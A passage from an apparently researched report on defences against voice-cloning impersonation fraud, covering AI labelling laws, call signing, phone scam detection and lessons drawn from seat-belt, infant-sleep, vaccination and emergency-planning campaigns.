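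Labelling some fakes may also make the unlabelled ones more believable. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this in 2020 with news headlines. Without any warnings, people were willing to share 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers put warnings on some of them, the figure fell to 16.1% for those with a warning but rose to 36.2% for those without. People apparently took a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline.

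These figures give a rough idea of how many fakes a platform must catch. If it labels a share c of them, sharing falls by 13.7 points on that share and rises by 6.4 points on the rest, so the labels do more good than harm when:

c × 13.7 > (1 − c) × 6.4

This is true when c is above 32%. LinkedIn and Pinterest were well above that level, while Instagram was well below it, at 14%. However, AI labels differ from fact-checkers' warnings, and the side effect presumably depends on how many fakes people expect the platform to catch, so a network that nobody trusts to label anything would give little false reassurance.

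The side effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as true. People then shared 26.9% of the unlabelled false headlines, slightly fewer than when no headlines were labelled. This is a good argument for signing genuine material as well as marking fakes. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* proposes labelling both human-made and AI-made images, but notes that nobody has tested whether this makes people more careful about unlabelled ones.

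### The labelling laws

Governments have begun to require what companies had promised to do voluntarily.

| Law | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | AI services add visible or audible labels and hidden ones; platforms check for them | 1 September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI companies mark output so that software can detect it; organisations that publish deepfakes disclose them | 2 August 2026 |
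| EU AI Act, marking by older systems | The same marking duty for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large AI companies add a hidden mark, offer a visible one and provide a public detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| The same Act, platforms | Large platforms keep provenance data and show it to users | January 2027 |
| The same Act, devices | Makers of cameras and other recording devices offer to add provenance data | 1 January 2028 |

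The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave older systems the extra four months. Companies that fail to mark their output now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). California had planned to start in January 2026, but in 2025 its legislature postponed the law and added the later duties (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The first stage covers companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users.

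The platform duty is most likely to improve the results in Indicator's table, because it requires platforms to read the marks. The duty to provide a detection tool is less promising. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 AI companies and found that seven had no dedicated public detector (*AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Only one of the existing detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

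Even 13 perfect detectors would protect few people, because someone would have to suspect a picture, save it, guess which company's software had made it, and upload it to one site after another. That is more work than agreeing on a code word, and a frightened parent would have to do it during the call. Journalists may find such tools useful, and platforms could run them on every upload so that the public wouldn't have to.

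The European rules also cover AI systems that talk to people on the phone. In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) gives a spoken statement at the start of the call as an example of how to tell people that they are talking to AI. AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. The Commission considers a distinctive tone insufficient on its own. China's technical standard, however, accepts a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Few people would know what it meant if they heard it in an impersonation call.

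A fraudster will not announce that his voice is artificial, but the law requires the company that builds the system to mark its output. To avoid the mark, he would have to find a company that ignores the law or adapt the software himself. Europe also has a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section on marking and detection. They include the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai. ElevenLabs, whose software was used to make the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, is not among them but must still comply with the law.

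### How telephone networks sign calls

American telephone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to attach a signed digital record to a customer's call, giving the caller's number, the number dialled and the time. The company also grades the call A, B or C. An A means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed the number, and a C means it is only passing on a call from elsewhere, often abroad. The recipient's company checks the signature and can show a "verified" mark, add a warning or block the call.

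Large American companies have had to use the system since June 2021, yet most calls still seem to arrive unsigned. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* lists 30.1% of calls as arriving signed with grade A, 3.3% with B and 8.3% with C, a total of 41.7%. Many calls start out signed but lose the signature when they cross older parts of the network that can't carry it. TransNexus suspects that some companies send calls that way to hide their part in them.

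TNS (2026), which also sells call-checking services, reports that 85% of traffic between the largest American carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller companies. TransNexus collects its figures from hundreds of companies that use its products. Many of them are presumably small, which would explain why its total is much lower. A fraudster can choose a small company, so a national average exaggerates the protection.

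By TransNexus's figures, 58% of calls are unsigned, so a warning on every unsigned call would appear far too often to be useful. The FCC, the American communications regulator, proposes stricter grading and fewer loopholes in *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), and asks for views on calls from abroad. France has gone further by requiring operators, since October 2024, to cut off calls whose numbers they can't authenticate, so customers don't have to interpret a label.

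Americans still receive many scam calls despite call signing. In a June 2025 AARP survey of 1,888 people aged 50 and over, 95% had received a scam call or illegal robocall in the past year, and 39% received them daily or almost daily. Many of these calls don't need a false number, because a fraudster can rent a real one or use a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards and places calls through them. According to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*, a summary from the mobile industry's trade body, even an A grade now gives less assurance that a call is legitimate.

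An A grade confirms that the customer is allowed to use the number. It was never meant to identify the speaker, and the customer could be a criminal or a piece of software. CallSphere's *STIR/SHAKEN A-Attestation for AI Voice Calls in 2026* (2026) explains how businesses that use AI voice agents can obtain an A grade for their calls. Most of these businesses are presumably honest, but the grade would look the same on a call from a voice clone.

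The system is more useful against a caller who fakes a number the victim already trusts, like the relatives' numbers in the *You Creep! It Really Worked!* experiment. If every network signed calls and blocked false numbers, the fraudster would have to ring from a number the family didn't recognise, and the family wouldn't have to learn anything new.

### Phones that screen calls and listen for scams

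Some phones can question a caller before ringing. Google has offered this on its Pixel phones since 2018, and Apple added a version to the iPhone in September 2025, which owners had to switch on. Apple's software answers calls from unsaved numbers, asks for the caller's name and reason for calling, and shows the reply on the screen. Robocalls often fail this test. A live fraudster can give a false name and a plausible reason, although some will hang up to avoid being recorded.

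Google's Scam Detection goes further by using an AI model on the phone to monitor the conversation for patterns typical of fraud, such as an urgent demand for gift cards. It warns the owner with a sound, a vibration and a message. This addresses the hardest step in the callback rule, because the warning arrives while the fraudster is still talking. The software can flag a scam whether the voice is real or cloned, because it checks for signs of fraud rather than signs of cloning.

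Google left Scam Detection for calls off by default when it released the feature in the United States in March 2025, although the equivalent for text messages was on by default. The difference is understandable, because people expect more privacy in a phone call, and the feature beeps to alert the other person that it is running. But the call version therefore has the same weakness as optional two-factor authentication, which is that the people most likely to turn it on are those who already worry about scams.

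The second gap, which matters more for voice cloning, is that Google designed the feature never to run on calls with saved contacts. If a fraudster fakes a daughter's number, the phone may treat the call as hers and leave the feature off. The handset's protection therefore depends on the network catching false numbers first.

Leaving out saved contacts makes sense because false alarms on their calls would far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one in 100,000 calls from saved contacts is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags one genuine call in 1,000. It would flag about 111 genuine calls for every fake it caught. These numbers are invented, but any detector for family calls would have the same problem, including one that listens for synthetic voices.

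Some people object to the listening itself. When Google previewed the feature in 2024, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called it dangerous. She argued that software built to spot scams could later look for other things, such as conversations about reproductive care. Google says the analysis happens on the phone and that the company doesn't receive the audio. That addresses the fear of eavesdropping today, but not Whittaker's concern about what a company or government might later do with the same software.

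Ordinary users may not know how the tools work. Bhatti and colleagues cite one study of people's misperceptions about scam detection on the phone, and others in which older adults helped design protections and raised concerns about trust, clarity and excessive warnings. A phone maker that wants to turn detection on by default should therefore explain in a sentence where the audio goes, and make detection easy to switch off. Even then, people might be less willing to accept a default feature that listens to their calls than default two-factor authentication.

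### Calls from a relative

A system that identified the person speaking, rather than the number calling, would come closer to replacing the voice as proof of identity. Some calling apps already do part of this. A WhatsApp or FaceTime call comes from an account, so an impostor can't just fake someone else's number and has to take over their account. A family that always used such an app would have more reason to doubt an urgent call from an ordinary number.

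The fraudster can explain away the strange number and the missing record by saying that the daughter has lost her phone, that the police have taken it, or that she is calling from a hospital. Each of these stories is sometimes true. Deborah Del Mastro's caller didn't need such an excuse, because he never claimed to be using her daughter's phone. A perfect provenance check would have shown that an unknown man was calling from his own number, which was what he wanted her to believe.

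## Public-health campaigns: seat belts, infant sleep and vaccination

Calls like Deborah Del Mastro's mean that protection against impersonation will always depend partly on what people do when the phone rings. Health and road-safety agencies have tried for half a century to change the behaviour of whole populations, and they can measure the results better than fraud campaigns can. Observers can count seat belts at the roadside, clinics record vaccinations, and researchers can use death certificates to check whether the changes saved lives.

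### What an average campaign achieves

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Mediated Health Communication Campaigns on Behavior* (Snyder, Hamilton and colleagues, 2004) combined the results of 48 American health campaigns that used television, radio or other mass media. On average, about 8% of the population changed their behaviour in the short term. A summary by The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work on such campaigns, gives separate averages for different kinds of campaign.

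| Kind of campaign | Average change in the share of people doing as asked |
|---|---|
| Backed by enforcement, such as fines for not wearing a seat belt | 17 points |
| Starting a new behaviour, without enforcement | 5 points |
| Preventing people from taking up a harmful behaviour | 3 points |
| Stopping an existing behaviour, without enforcement | 3 points |

Agreeing on a code word and calling back are both new behaviours that nobody enforces, so the natural forecast for a campaign promoting either is a gain of about 5 points. Without enforcement, getting people to start a behaviour was only slightly easier than getting them to stop one. Enforcement may not explain all of the 17 points, since a seat belt is already in the car and takes two seconds to fasten.

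Even 5 points may be too high for a behaviour that few people have taken up. Across a later set of 61 campaigns, the average correlation with behaviour was 0.05. Snyder and Hamilton (2000), in *U.S. health campaign effectiveness*, read such correlations directly as percentages, so that 0.09 means roughly 9% more people. That works only when about half of people do the thing in question. For two groups of equal size, one of which saw the campaign:

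difference between the groups = 2 × r × √(p × (1 − p))

In this formula, r is the correlation and p is the share of both groups combined who adopt the behaviour. With r at 0.05, a campaign could raise a common behaviour from 47.5% to 52.5%, but it would raise the share of New Zealanders with a code word only from 7% to just under 10%. The campaigns that measured knowledge changed it about twice as much as behaviour. They made no clear difference to people's confidence that they could do what the campaign asked.

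Wakefield, Loken and Hornik (2010), in *Use of mass media campaigns to change health behaviour*, reviewed campaigns on subjects from smoking to blood donation. They concluded that campaigns are more likely to succeed with an occasional act, such as a vaccination, than with a daily habit, such as diet. Campaigns also work better when the service people need already exists. Advertisements for cervical screening had little or no detectable effect in places without organised screening, but in places with it, advertisements and reminder letters led more women to be screened.

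Between 1998 and 2004, the US Congress spent nearly $1 billion on anti-drug advertisements. They did not reduce marijuana use among young people, and heavier exposure may have made some keener to try it, possibly because the advertisements implied that everyone else already had. Parents talked to their children about drugs more, as the campaign asked, but did not supervise them more closely, which requires continuing effort rather than an occasional act. This is mildly encouraging for code words, which also begin with a family conversation.

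Campaigns about heart attacks resemble the callback rule more closely, because they ask people to act quickly in an emergency that most will rarely face. Wakefield and colleagues report that people learned more about the symptoms, but found no lasting fall in deaths or in how long patients took to get help. A fraud campaign could fail in the same way even if it improves people's knowledge.

Campaigns that hand out the necessary equipment do somewhat better than the 5-point average. The Community Guide's *New Publications Show Health Communication Works* reports a median gain of 8.4 points for these campaigns, with 8.6 for child car seats and 4.0 for condoms. The Hokkaido police card, which has spaces for relatives' numbers and a code word, is a cheap example of such equipment.

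### Seat belts: persuasion, law and visible enforcement

Britain first tried to persuade people to wear seat belts, spending £1.8 million on two national campaigns in 1979–80 (Hansard, 1981). The government then tested a new approach on television in the Midlands, which brought belt use there to 34.1%. *Two Years' Experience with the Seat Belt Law in Britain* (Mackay, 1985) reports that voluntary use never exceeded 30% to 40%. Parliament made belts compulsory in the front seats from January 1983, and use rose to 90%. According to a UK government press release, it has stayed there since.

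Seat-belt laws had a less durable effect in North America. Tison and Williams (2010) report in *Analyzing the First Years of the Click It or Ticket Mobilizations* that three-quarters of Ontario drivers buckled up as soon as the law took effect, but a third of those had stopped within six months. Drivers had noticed that police were barely enforcing the law. Canadian provinces responded in the early 1980s with short bursts of ticketing that they advertised in advance, and national belt use had reached 90% by 1994.

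The small city of Elmira, New York, copied the Canadian method. It ran a week of publicity with local officers on television and radio, then a week of warnings, then a week of tickets. Belt use fell afterwards, but rose to 80% when the city repeated the campaign the next year. North Carolina then tried the same approach statewide, under the name Click It or Ticket.

| Place | Measure | Belt use before | Just after | Later |
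|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1983 | Law | About 40% | 90% | Still about 90% |
| Ontario, 1976 | Law, little enforcement | 23% | 75% | 50% after six months |
| Elmira, 1980s | Advertised ticketing | 49% | 77% | 66% after four months |
| North Carolina, from 1993 | Repeated advertised ticketing | 60–65% | 80% | 84% |

*Reviews of Evidence Regarding Interventions to Increase the Use of Safety Belts* (Dinh-Zarr, Sleet and colleagues, 2001) covers dozens of American and Canadian evaluations, which allow a rough estimate of what each measure adds. Belt laws raised observed use by a median of 33 percentage points. "Primary" laws, which let police stop a car solely because someone is unbelted, raised use by 14 points more than "secondary" laws, which require another reason for the stop. Extra enforcement with publicity added 16 points while it lasted, and use was still 9 points above its starting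 level some months later. These gains can't simply be added together, because each study started from a different level of belt use.

When researchers asked people whether they wore seat belts instead of observing them on the road, they found a gain of only 16 points from a law. Some drivers had presumably claimed to wear a belt before the law made them wear one. Surveys before and after a fraud campaign could likewise fail to show a real gain if people were already exaggerating how often they verified callers.

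In May 2002 a group of states ran seat-belt enforcement drives with different amounts of advertising, which helps to separate the effect of advertising from that of enforcement. *Evaluation of Click It or Ticket Model Programs* (Solomon, Ulmer and Preusser, 2002) compared belt use before and after the drives.

| States | Belt use before | Gain in points | Share of non-wearers who started |
|---|---|---|---|
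| Ten with full paid advertising and ticketing | 68.5% | 8.6 | 27% |
| Four with limited or different advertising | 70.3% | 2.7 | 9% |
| Four with ticketing but no paid advertising | 77.2% | 0.5 | 2% |

The last column divides the gain by the share who were unbelted at the start, because the four states without paid advertising had less room to improve. They still did much worse. The states were not assigned at random, so some of the gap may have other causes. Advertising alone doesn't account for the gains either, because in the ten full-programme states the largest gains came after ticketing began, not during the weeks of advertisements before it.

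Police raised seat-belt use without fining many people. In Mississippi they wrote 9 tickets for every 10,000 residents, and belt use rose by 7.7 points. If the people observed were typical of all residents, about 85 people started buckling up for each ticket. New York wrote four times as many tickets per resident without paid advertising and gained 4.5 points. Drivers respond to the fine they expect, and most learn about it from an advertisement or from a neighbour who has paid one.

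In later results, ticketing seems to matter more than advertising. Tison and Williams compared the five states where belt use rose most between the late 1990s and 2006 with the five where it rose least. Both groups had spent similar amounts on advertising, but the successful states had issued tickets at almost twice the rate. This is consistent with the 2002 comparison, because by then nearly every state was advertising and the difference in belt use came from the amount of ticketing.

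Seat belt use in the United States rose from 14% in 1983, the year before New York passed the first state law, to 91.3% in 2025, according to *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. National use stayed between 66% and 69% from 1993 to 1999 and began rising again only when enforcement drives spread.

Deaths fell by less than you would expect from these figures. A lap-and-shoulder belt cuts the risk of dying in a car crash by about 45%, so a law that raises belt use from 14% to 47% should cut deaths by about 16%. Dinh-Zarr and colleagues found a median fall of 9%. One of their explanations is that the drivers most likely to crash, such as young men and drunk drivers, are the least likely to obey the law.

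The same pattern held in 2024, when about 9% of front-seat occupants were unbelted but they made up 40% of those who died in daytime crashes. By the formula used earlier for Japanese fraud victims, their risk was nearly seven times that of people who wore belts. Belts account for less than a twofold difference, so the people who still don't wear one must also be in more dangerous crashes. A fraud campaign will probably have a similar problem. If the first 5% of households to adopt the callback rule are the careful ones, losses will fall by much less than 5%.

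### Putting babies to sleep on their backs

In 1992 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to put babies to sleep on their stomachs, a position that research had linked to sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of a child under one. A national campaign called Back to Sleep followed in 1994. In national surveys, about 13% of babies slept on their backs in 1992 and about 75% by 2006.

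*Using surveillance data to inform a SUID reduction strategy in Massachusetts* reports that the SIDS rate fell 53% between 1992 and 2001. *Cardiac Ion Channelopathies and the Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* reports a fall from about 1.45 deaths per 1,000 births in the 1980s to about 0.55 in the 2000s. In a country with about four million births a year, that drop means roughly 3,600 fewer deaths annually.

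Few campaigns have better evidence of saving lives without a law than the one on infant sleep. It had no control group, and some of the later fall in sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) reflects coroners now more often recording such deaths as suffocation or as having no known cause. But the rate fell as parents changed their babies' sleeping position, and it also fell sharply in other countries that gave the same advice.

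The instruction was unusually easy to follow. It cost nothing, needed no equipment, and one parent could follow it without anyone else's agreement. First-time parents had no old habit to break, and they practised the new one several times a day. They also saw doctors and nurses regularly in the weeks when they were forming the habit, and the campaign targeted medical staff as well as the public.

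Hearing the advice from more sources seems to have helped. Marian Willinger and colleagues, who ran the national surveys, reported in 2000 that parents who recalled hearing it from one source, such as a doctor, a nurse or television, were about twice as likely to put the baby on its back as parents who recalled none. Parents who recalled four sources were much more likely still. Parents who were already following the advice may have remembered it better, so the true effect is probably smaller.

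Older relatives could work against a campaign. *Prevalence and associated factors of supine sleep position in 3-month-old infants* studied babies born in the Brazilian city of Pelotas in 2015, six years after a national campaign for back sleeping. Hardly any slept on their stomachs, but 43% usually slept on their sides. Side sleeping was more common when the mother had taken advice from the baby's father or grandparents. The American Academy of Pediatrics also accepted side sleeping until 2005, when it began recommending the back only. When campaigners revise a rule, they have to reach everyone again, including grandparents who learned the old one.

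Progress stopped in the early 2000s. The SIDS rate was flat from 2001 to 2006, and the share of babies sleeping on their backs levelled off at about that time. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants*, a study of 9,396 infants, found no overall change in sleep position between 2016 and 2022. At four months, 12% were not sleeping on their backs. The share was substantially higher among Black infants and in households with low incomes, little education or a smoker. Bombard, Kortsmit and colleagues (2018), in *Vital Signs*, put sleep-related deaths of all kinds at about 3,500 a year.

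Rates of sudden unexpected infant death, a broader category than SIDS, differ widely between racial and ethnic groups. *Modifiable sleep-related risk factors in infant deaths in Cook County, Illinois* reports 2016 rates of 177 per 100,000 births among Black infants, 197 among American Indian and Alaska Native infants, and 85 among white infants. Sleep position is only one of the causes. Hispanic families, many of them poor, had the lowest rate of the four groups at 52, so poverty alone can't explain the pattern. Repeating the same advertisement is unlikely to help people who have heard the message for thirty years and have some reason not to follow it, such as a baby who won't settle on its back.

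### Vaccination: appointments, plans and reminders

Many people who intend to have a flu vaccination never get round to it. Researchers have therefore run randomised trials of ways to help people act on a decision they have largely made, measuring how many people were vaccinated rather than how many intended to be.

| Trial | People | What the researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretchen Chapman and colleagues, 2010 | 478 university employees | A pre-booked appointment, compared with a link for booking one | 45% had the vaccination, compared with 33% |
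| Katherine Milkman and colleagues, 2011 | 3,272 employees of one company | A blank space on the clinic notice to write in a date and time | 4.2 points above a rate of 33% |
| Milkman and colleagues, 2021 | 47,306 patients with a doctor's appointment | 19 different text-message reminders | About 2 points above 42% on average; best version 4.6 points |
| Hengchen Dai and colleagues, 2021 | 93,354 patients eligible for a Covid vaccine | A text message with a booking link | 3.6 points above about 14% |

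Chapman and colleagues emailed half of the employees in their study the time and place of a flu vaccination appointment, which they could change or cancel, and emailed the other half a link to book one. Both groups were offered the same vaccine at the same price and were free to refuse it. The vaccination rate was 12 percentage points higher in the group with pre-booked appointments. That is a large difference for a change of this kind, though with 478 people the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 20 points. More than half of the pre-booked group still went unvaccinated, because a pre-booked appointment only helps people who turn up, whereas Google's automatic enrolment in two-factor authentication protected people who did nothing.

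In the 2011 trial, every employee received a notice of when free flu clinics would be held at work. Some notices also had a box for writing the date and time the employee planned to go. Nobody collected the answers. These notices raised vaccination by 4.2 points, about as much as a typical media campaign, and printing a box costs almost nothing. A version that asked only for the date raised vaccination by 1.5 points, which could have been chance, so the benefit seems to come from making the plan specific.

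The text messages in the 2021 flu trial worked best when they said that a vaccine was reserved for the patient and read like ordinary messages from a doctor's office. Jokes and interactive messages did worse. In a similar trial with nearly 690,000 Walmart pharmacy customers, the messages again raised vaccination by about 2 percentage points on average, and those saying that a flu shot was "waiting for you" were again among the most effective.

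Dai and colleagues also sent a second reminder a week later to people who had not booked, which added just over one percentage point. Pairing the first reminder with a video that addressed doubts about the vaccine made no detectable difference. In an online survey, people's stated intentions followed a different pattern from what patients did. A bank that asks customers which fraud warning they prefer may therefore choose the wrong one.

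These methods mainly help people who are already willing, whereas requirements also affect people who are not. In 2008 BJC HealthCare, a hospital group based in St Louis, made flu vaccination a condition of employment, with medical and religious exemptions. The share of staff vaccinated rose from 71% the year before to over 98%. A hospital can enforce this rule because it knows who has been vaccinated and can dismiss those who refuse.

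### What a campaign against impersonation could borrow

The rules below for fraud campaigns are inferences from these health and road-safety examples, and nobody appears to have tested them against impersonation.

A campaign should ask for one act, as earlier campaigns asked parents to put babies to sleep on their backs and drivers to buckle their seat belts. The equivalent here is to hang up and call back. A campaign can also turn part of that habit into a one-off task, which Wakefield and colleagues' review suggests is easier to promote. For example, saving the bank's real number in the phone under a name like "Call bank back here" takes a minute and leaves the person with one less thing to do when frightened. Campaigners should keep the same wording for decades, because side sleeping continued long after the advice that allowed it had changed.

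**Campaigns should reach people when they are already dealing with someone they trust.** Infant-sleep campaigns did this in the maternity ward. For impersonation, staff could help customers save the number and suggest a family code word when they open a bank account or sign a phone contract. Family phone plans are especially promising because one company deals with several relatives at once. Older people who rarely open accounts still visit their doctor for a flu vaccination every autumn, and a nurse could give them a card like Hokkaido's while they wait.

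A code word also needs a second person, who is usually not in the shop. Instead of telling the customer to "talk to your family", the form could use the date and time box to ask when they will next all be together, and offer to send a reminder that day. The reminder shouldn't contain the code word. Judging by the vaccination trials, a gain of a few percentage points would be a good result.

**Companies could do the preparation for people and let them decline.** Phone makers or networks could put 159 into the contacts of every new British phone, and the equivalent number into phones sold elsewhere. Banks could switch on call-status messages like Starling's by default. These measures would work like a pre-booked vaccination appointment, with the advantage that the customer doesn't have to travel.

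**The message needs repeating.** *Evaluation of the population-level impacts of the LiveLighter® obesity prevention campaign* cites research on anti-smoking advertising which suggests that the target audience must see an advertisement about once a week, on average, before behaviour changes, and that the effect fades quickly once funding ends. That is far more often than the six-week interval suggested by Britain's fraud experiments. Few governments would pay for weekly advertising indefinitely, but banks and telephone companies already send statements and bills, and could print the same few words on every one.

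**People should be able to see others doing it.** Anyone in a car can see who has buckled up, and support for strict belt laws grew as belts became normal, but nobody sees a stranger hang up on a fraudster. The most visible substitute would be genuine callers inviting people to ring back. Customers who hear this from their bank, surgery and gas company will find it less rude to hang up on an unexpected caller and ring back. Campaigns should also avoid implying that everybody gets fooled, because that could make being fooled seem normal, as anti-marijuana advertisements may have done for marijuana use.

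**Enforcement, where possible.** Enforcement had the largest effect in the campaign averages, but it is the hardest thing to copy. Police cannot see whether a family has a code word, and fining people for being deceived would be cruel and impractical. Companies are easier to check. An inspector posing as a customer can find out whether a bank's staff ask for personal details when they call customers, and publicity about a few fines might change the behaviour of many firms, as the tickets in Mississippi did with drivers.

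In 1984 American regulators used a more indirect form of pressure, telling carmakers to fit airbags or automatic belts unless states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws. Many states then passed such laws. A government could similarly tell banks that it will impose a stricter system unless, by a certain date, say, two-thirds of customers have a working way to check a call. Banks would then have a reason to care whether customers were using it, and would have to measure that use properly.

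### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike viruses, fraudsters can read the campaign against them and change their script. Once banks start inviting customers to set up a code word, somebody will ring pretending to be the bank and offer to set one up. If a doctor's surgery texts patients about scams, a fraudster can copy the text and add a link. The best vaccination messages sounded like ordinary messages from the clinic, which are also the easiest to fake. Any reminder about impersonation should therefore contain no link, no number to ring and no request for information.

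Advice on verifying callers has to keep working after fraudsters learn it. Seat belts and putting babies to sleep on their backs protect people no matter who knows about them. The callback rule comes closest to this, because a fraudster who knows the rule can only try to talk people out of using it.

Vaccination also protects people who haven't had it, because an infection that meets enough immune people dies out. Fraud may not have a comparable threshold within reach. A scam remains profitable while:

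chance that a call succeeds × average takings > cost of a call

Suppose, using invented figures, that one call in 500 brings in $5,000 and each call costs $1 of a gang's time. The average call earns $10, so the public would have to cut the success rate by 90% before the gang stopped making a profit. If an AI caller reduced the cost to ten cents, the cut would have to be 99%. Cheaper calls always raise the level of protection a country needs. Below that level, gangs can keep calling until they find someone unprotected, and they may switch to a different story or a country where fewer people check who is calling.

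Health campaigners also had more time. Seat-belt use in the United States took 42 years to rise from 14% to 91%, with laws in almost every state and police enforcing them on the roads. Voice cloning went from a specialist technique to a $5 subscription in a small fraction of that time.

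## Household plans for fires and disasters

A household emergency plan is the closest match to a family code word. Families agree on both in advance, for an emergency that most will never have, and both are useless if people forget them. American fire services and disaster agencies have promoted such plans for decades, and their surveys have measured how many families make a plan and how many rehearse it.

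### How many households have a plan

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has run a public campaign called Ready since 2003, according to Mitcham and Watson's *The Positive Influence of Individual-Level Disaster Preparedness* (2025). It was still telling households to make a plan in September 2026 (FEMA, 2026). FEMA's *2023 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2024) questioned 7,604 adults online, and 89% of them had seen or heard advice on preparing for disasters in the past year. Only 37% had made a plan in that year, 18% had tested a plan for contacting their family, and 15% had practised drills or emergency habits.

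The 37% figure understates how many households have a plan, because the survey asked what people had done in the last year. A family that made a plan in 2019 and kept it had no reason to report it.

The figure was 41% in 2022, and FEMA (2020) gave 48% for 2020. Over the same two years, the share who had gathered supplies apparently fell from 81% to 33%. That drop is too large to be real, so the questions must have changed. FEMA also dropped telephone interviews after its *2022 National Household Survey on Disaster Preparedness* (2023). The figures therefore can't establish that plans have become less common, but they give no sign of an increase either.

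FEMA suggests that informing the 11% of people who had not come across advice could have a large effect, because 38% of them had taken at least one of twelve recommended steps, compared with 92% of those who had come across advice. But people who are preparing look for advice, so the advice may not have caused the whole difference. Even if it did, informing everyone would raise the overall share who had taken a step only from 86% to 92%.

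People aged 60 and over felt as well prepared as younger adults but had done less. In the past year, 28% had made a plan, compared with 41% of younger adults, and 10% had tested a family communication plan, compared with 21%. Some have nobody at home to plan with. Disadvantaged people were about as likely as others to take steps that cost nothing. For example, 37% had made a plan, compared with 38% of others.

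### From talking to rehearsing

*Prevalence of Residential Smoke Alarms and Fire Escape Plans in the U.S.* (Ballesteros and Kresnow, 2007) analysed telephone interviews with 9,684 households from 2001 to 2003. About 52% had a fire escape plan, but fewer than half of those had ever practised it. Only 8.3% of all households practised every six months, the interval fire-safety experts recommend.

Other surveys show a similar drop. In two sets of figures from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes American fire codes, 71% and 66% of Americans had a plan. Safety+Health's *Survey finds many families do not have a fire plan* reports a poll of parents by the insurer Liberty Mutual. The American Red Cross' *Red Cross Survey Misperceptions About Home Fires Could End in Tragedy* covers a 2015 poll on whether parents had talked to their families about fire safety at all.

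| Survey | Talked or made a plan | Rehearsed (share of everyone asked) |
|---|---|---|
| Ballesteros and Kresnow | 52% had an escape plan | 23% ever; 8% every six months |
| NFPA, higher figures | 71% had an escape plan | 33% |
| NFPA, lower figures | 66% had an escape plan | 23% |
| Safety+Health | 62% of parents had made or discussed a plan | 19% in the past year |
| American Red Cross | 52% of parents had talked about fire safety | 10% of families had held drills at home |

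Families can feel ready without having rehearsed or even made a plan. The American Red Cross' *New Red Cross Survey Shows Many Americans Overconfident and Underprepared* found that 80% of respondents believed everyone in their household knew what to do when a smoke alarm went off, but fewer than half had an escape plan. The NFPA found that only 8% said their first thought on hearing an alarm would be to get out. Among the parents in the Liberty Mutual survey who had never made or discussed a plan, 61% said it had not occurred to them. A prompt might be enough to get some of these parents to start.

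All these figures are self-reported, and inspections of smoke alarms suggest how far off they may be. Ballesteros and Kresnow cite a telephone survey in which 71% of households said they had a working alarm. Six months later, inspectors visited homes in the same area and found working alarms in 49% of them. In another study, only 52% of people who said they had a working alarm actually had one, while everyone who said they had none was right. Inspectors can test an alarm by pressing a button, but it is much harder to check whether a family really has the escape plan that a respondent reports.

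### What gets families to make a plan

The trial most like a campaign for code words took place in Los Angeles in 2007. *Improving Latino disaster preparedness using social networks* (2009) reports that researchers randomly assigned 231 Latino residents to join small-group discussions led by a local health promoter or to receive a mailer written for their community. Among people who had no family communication plan at the start, 70.4% of the discussion group said they had one three months later, compared with 42.3% of the mailer group.

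That 28-point gap is several times what a typical media campaign achieves, but it depends on self-reports, and people who had met the health promoter may have felt more pressure to say yes. Nearly a fifth of the participants dropped out. According to *The Effectiveness of Disaster Risk Communication*, a systematic review, the discussion group was slightly better prepared on most measures before the trial began.

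Giving people emergency advice by phone doesn't always work better than giving them a brochure. In *The Effectiveness of Two Interventions for Improving Knowledge of Emergency Preparedness*, Alper, Gargano and colleagues (2025) assigned 705 New Yorkers who had lived through the September 11 attacks to receive either a pocket brochure or a 15-minute phone call covering the same advice. Two months later, the share with an emergency communication plan had risen from about 45% to 58%, and the phone call had done no better than the brochure. The trial had no untreated group, so it is unclear how much of the rise was due to either one. The first survey had also asked everyone about each preparedness item, which may have prompted some to act.

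The discussions in Los Angeles may have worked better than the calls in New York because people heard their neighbours making plans, or because they spent more time on the subject. The systematic review also describes a flood programme whose participants had higher odds of having held a family meeting or an evacuation drill than people in other areas, by a factor of between 6 and 50 depending on the measure. Even a sixfold increase in the odds would raise a share from 20% to 60%, though other differences between the areas may explain some of the gap.

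Home visits can combine planning with rehearsal. *Domestic fire emergency escape plans among the aged in NSW, Australia* describes a programme in which volunteers and firefighters visited older people, helped those without an escape plan to make one, and practised it with them. The residents also had to list people to call and talk to about the plan. A visitor could help set up a code word in the same way, by having the older person ring a son or daughter during the visit to agree on one.

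In the Great Southern California ShakeOut, an earthquake drill, people practise dropping to the floor, taking cover and holding on. *Who Participates in the Great ShakeOut?* reports that participants mentioned this most often, while about a third did something with other people, such as attending a meeting or practising a plan for reuniting their family. The survey covered only people who took part, so it can't show how many others the event persuaded to prepare. It does suggest that even keen participants are more likely to do the part they don't have to arrange with anyone else.

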